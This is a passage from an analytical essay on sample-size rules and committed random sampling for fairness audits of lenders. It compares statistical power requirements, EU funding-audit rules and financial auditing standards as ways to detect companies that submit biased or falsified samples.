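A fixed minimum sample size works for lenders of any size, provided their approval rates are close to those the regulator assumed. At approval rates of 3% and 1.5%, a sample of 1,000 contains about 22 approvals, and the test misses most tilted samples.

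A 10% sample is too small to give 95% power for the small lender and about 280 times as large as the large lender needs. A 10% sample reaches that power only if the dataset has at least 6,400 records, and a 20% sample only if it has at least about 2,800. When approvals are rare, these minimums rise to 81,000 records for a 10% sample and 36,000 for a 20% sample.

Setting a minimum sample size for each group protects small groups, which a minimum for the total sample can't do. It also makes bias harder to hide by altering answers, since Godinot and colleagues show that a few false answers are enough to hide it when one group is small. But finding enough members of a small group can be hard. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, *ProxyGuard* (2026) estimates that an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records to find 500 members. The large lender has 40,000 applicants from such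 a group, but the small one has 40.

A minimum should count people rather than records, because one person can have several records. In *Same Model, Different People*, one comparison between ethnic groups relies on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which came from 38 and 24 patients. The minimum should also count cases of the rarer outcome. *KAISEN* calculates the smallest detectable difference from the number of positive cases in the smallest group, because a large group with few positive cases provides little information about error rates.

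Requiring a minimum statistical power would account for all of this. To reach 95% power, the small lender would have to supply about 520 records and the large one about 710. If approvals are rare, they would need about 1,640 and 9,000. But somebody has to choose how much hidden bias the test should detect and estimate the approval rates, and a company has an interest in disputing both.

A regulator could avoid most of the dispute over approval rates by requiring a sample to contain 200 approvals instead of a fixed number of records. With equal numbers from each group, that would take about 890 records from either lender at ordinary approval rates, and about 8,900 from the large lender if approvals are rare. The small lender with rare approvals has only 45 approvals, so it would have to hand over all its records.

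Even the full data would not show whether that small lender's system meets the 0.8 mark in the long run. With 30 approvals in one group and 15 in the other, the 95% interval around its ratio of 0.5 runs from 0.27 to 0.92. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) passes a model only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, and gives the verdict "Insufficient Information" if the interval is too wide. A regulator that adopted this verdict would remove a reason for companies to hand over as few records as possible.

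European law already combines several kinds of minimum in audits of EU-funded projects. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) gives formulas for the sample size, with a confidence level of at least 60% where the management system is reliable and at least 90% where it is not. A statistical sample must also contain at least 30 units, with at least three from each randomly sampled subgroup. A minimum share of 10% applies only to non-statistical samples from populations of fewer than 300 units. For programmes with good controls, the authority may cap the sample at 50 to limit the burden.

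Fairness regulators could copy this structure, but they would need larger samples. The best test would catch the lender's tilt only 17% of the time with 30 records and 22% of the time with 50.

### If the authority has the full data, why test a sample?

An authority that can see every decision can calculate the ratio itself, so a rule about sample size looks pointless.

Cost, the usual reason for sampling, is a weak reason when an audit only has to calculate a disparate impact ratio. The calculation needs just two columns, group and decision, and a computer can count 2 million rows in seconds. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, auditors may accept the uncertainty of a sample only if the cost and time of examining everything justify it. Cost becomes a good reason when somebody has to check each record against the original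 application. At half an hour per record, 710 records would take 355 hours and 2 million would take a million hours.

A better reply is that authorities review only some audits. Suppose the authority demands the full data from one company in ten, and companies submit their samples before they know which companies it will choose. Nobody tests the other nine samples, so a larger minimum sample size protects the public in those cases only by deterring companies from cheating.

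Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give a formula for deterrence that fits this case. If p is the chance of detection, a company that cares only about its expected profit has no reason to cheat when

penalty ÷ gain from cheating ≥ (1 − p) ÷ p

If the authority reviews one audit in ten and always detects a tilted sample, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain. If it detects only 58% of tilted samples, as with the small lender's 10% share, the penalty has to be 16 times the gain. At 95% power, it falls to 9.5 times. A larger sample therefore lowers the required penalty, but reviewing twice as many audits would lower it more.

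The strongest reason to test the sample is that it can help prove misconduct. When an authority finds a ratio of 0.5 in the full data and 0.8 in the sample, the lender can plausibly blame chance if the sample has 100 records, but not if it has 1,000. This matters wherever the law punishes misleading records separately from unfair decisions. But the test shows only that the records were probably not a random draw. A faulty database query or an export from a single branch could have the same effect, so the authority needs other evidence of intent.

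The objection is therefore right about the ratio. An authority that has the full data should calculate the ratio directly from it and use the sample only to judge how the company behaved.

Cryptography may eventually make samples unnecessary for estimating the ratio, even for an authority that never sees the full data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a design in which a bank commits to a dataset and then proves to its regulator that its fairness measures are within set limits, without revealing any records. Somebody would still have to look at some of the records to check that they are true.

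### Letting the auditor draw the sample

A company can't bias a sample that it doesn't choose. The EU's rules for audits of large online platforms, published on EUR-Lex, already leave the choice to the auditor, who has to justify it in the audit report. In EU funding audits, one body sometimes draws the sample and another examines it. Interact's *Q&A* (2021) describes a plan for cross-border programmes in which the European Commission draws one random sample across all of them, and the programmes' own audit authorities examine the selected projects.

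A fairness auditor could do the drawing with a list of all the company's records and a random number generator. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor, and the company could alter a record after learning that the auditor had picked it. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to solve both problems:

1. The company calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every record. It mixes in a secret random value so that nobody can guess the contents, then signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers.
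2. A few seconds later, a public network releases a random number that neither the company nor the auditor could predict.
3. That number and the registered list together determine which records the company has to reveal, and anyone can repeat the calculation.
4. The auditor checks each revealed record against its hash. If the company can't produce a selected record, that record counts as a failure.

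The protocol needs little computing time or storage. Committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and at about 67 bytes per item, 2 million records would need about 134 megabytes. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and too few members of the random-number network collude to control it. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the protocol only on local servers and plan to use it first for AI benchmarks, so nobody yet knows how it would work in a fairness audit.

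A company could still register many versions of the same list and present only the one with the most favourable draw. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a list has 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and the auditor samples 10%. Five hidden attempts raise the company's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. NoCherry therefore allows only one registration under a name agreed in advance, and the auditor later queries the servers to check what the company registered. This safeguard fails if the authority lets the company start again under another name, although with a large sample even repeated draws are unlikely to produce a passing ratio.

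Letting the auditor draw the sample hardly changes the number of records needed, since showing that a lender fails takes about as many as detecting a tilted sample. But nobody has to compare the sample with the full data, so the audit no longer depends on an authority stepping in. The auditor can also meet a minimum sample size for each group without seeing the whole dataset. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a way to draw random samples of equal size from two groups of committed records. The auditor learns how large the groups are and which records are in the sample, but little else.

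A commitment prevents the company from changing its records later, but it can't show that they were true or complete. If the company removes unfavourable cases or alters decisions before it commits, even a random sample will reproduce the distortion. Regular commitments would make this harder, because a lender that committed to its decisions every month would have to falsify them before it knew whether anyone would audit them.

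### How financial auditors choose their samples

Financial auditors also face false and missing records. Hong Kong has adopted the international standard on sampling, ISA 530, as HKICPA's *Hong Kong Standard on Auditing 530, Audit Sampling* (2009). It makes the auditor responsible for the sample size and the selection. Every item must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must obtain evidence that the list of items is complete. *AS 2315* also calls for the auditor to select from all the items.

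Neither standard sets a minimum sample size. The size depends mainly on the "tolerable misstatement", which is the largest error the auditor can accept, and on the risk of approving accounts that contain a larger one. In a fairness audit, these correspond to the smallest hidden bias that matters and the chance of missing it. Requiring a minimum statistical power would therefore be closest to established practice.

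The standards also give regulators a reason to avoid a percentage rule. According to the PCAOB, the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small. For small populations, HKICPA says sampling is often less efficient than other ways of obtaining evidence. For a lender with 2,000 records, the obvious alternative is to examine the group and decision in every record.

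*AS 2315* lets auditors use a smaller sample if they have other evidence. In its model, when the risk of error is at its highest,

acceptable risk in the sample = acceptable overall risk ÷ (chance that the company's controls miss an error × chance that the auditor's other checks miss it)

If the acceptable overall risk is 5%, and the controls and the other checks would each miss an error half the time, the sample can be allowed to miss it up to 20% of the time. For the lender, this would lower the required power from 95% to 80% and the number of records from 710 to 410. A fairness regulator could use the same principle to reward companies with good safeguards, but only if somebody independent has tested them.

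#### Checking for false and missing records

Finding false records takes a much smaller sample than finding a tilted one. In an example from *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds no faults in 60 items may conclude that the fault rate is probably not above 5%. If 5% of items were faulty, the chance that 60 random ones would all be sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the general rule for 95% confidence:

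records to check ≈ 3 ÷ fault rate

The lender would have to falsify the decision in about 5% of its records to raise its ratio from 0.5 to 0.8. An auditor who compared 60 randomly drawn records with the original applications would probably find at least one false decision, which is enough to expose a false dataset. The same comparison may not expose a tilted sample, because every record in it may be genuine. When approvals are rare, the lender can reach 0.8 by falsifying only about 0.5% of its records, so the auditor has to check about 600 to have the same chance of finding a false decision.

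An auditor can't find missing records by sampling the recorded ones. *AS 2315* suggests starting from another source that includes them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. A fairness auditor could draw names from application receipts or credit-bureau enquiries and look for them in the lender's committed dataset. If 5% of applicants were missing, a sample of 60 names would again have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

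### What larger samples cost

Audit samples contain personal data, and European data protection law limits the use of such data to what is necessary. A company or auditor can justify 710 records with a power calculation, but it would struggle to justify 200,000 just because a rule requires 10%. If the dataset stayed the same, five audits that each drew an independent 10% sample would reveal about 41% of it. An auditor can limit this exposure by requesting only the group and decision for most records, and the full application for the 60 or so it checks in detail.

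Companies also worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies refusing access to their models might supply more records instead, although the extra records would do little to reveal false answers.

Many companies don't know their applicants' ethnicity or disability status. If only 40% of applicants disclose this information, the auditor has to draw about 1,775 records to get 710 usable ones. The small lender would have only 800 usable records in its whole dataset.

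Small companies bear a heavier burden under almost any rule that protects their applicants. The small lender has to supply 520 records, or 26% of its data, while the large one supplies 0.04%. A cap like the one for EU funding audits would relieve small companies but leave their applicants almost unprotected. A small company could instead give the authority a table of every applicant's group and decision, without names, which would be cheaper and more effective. The company would then need to retrieve original applications only for the detailed check.

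#### Honest companies that fail the test

If the sample is a random draw from the reference data, a larger sample doesn't raise the false alarm rate. But at a 5% rate, an authority that tested 1,000 honest companies would flag about 50. The PCAOB treats the equivalent mistake, rejecting sound accounts, as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. A fairness authority could similarly respond to a flag by drawing a second random sample. Only two or three of the 50 honest companies would fail again.

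Larger samples raise the false alarm rate if the reference data are slightly wrong. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) shows a similar problem in simulated cities where all decisions were fair. When the auditor's model of a fair city left out some legitimate variation, it flagged 11% of the cities with 400 observations each, 16% with 800 and 21% with 1,600. A correct model flagged about 5% at every size.

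The same could happen to an honest lender that updates a few decisions between drawing the sample and handing over its full data. Suppose the updates leave 8 of every 1,000 records in a different box. Even if every change made the sample look fairer, the ratio would rise only from 0.50 to 0.54. A chi-square test would flag the lender about 7% of the time with 700 records, about 35% with 10,000 and almost always with 200,000. A 10% rule would therefore make the large lender look dishonest because of a clerical delay. The authority can reduce this risk by making sure both sets of records cover the same dates and by ignoring mismatches too small to affect the verdict.
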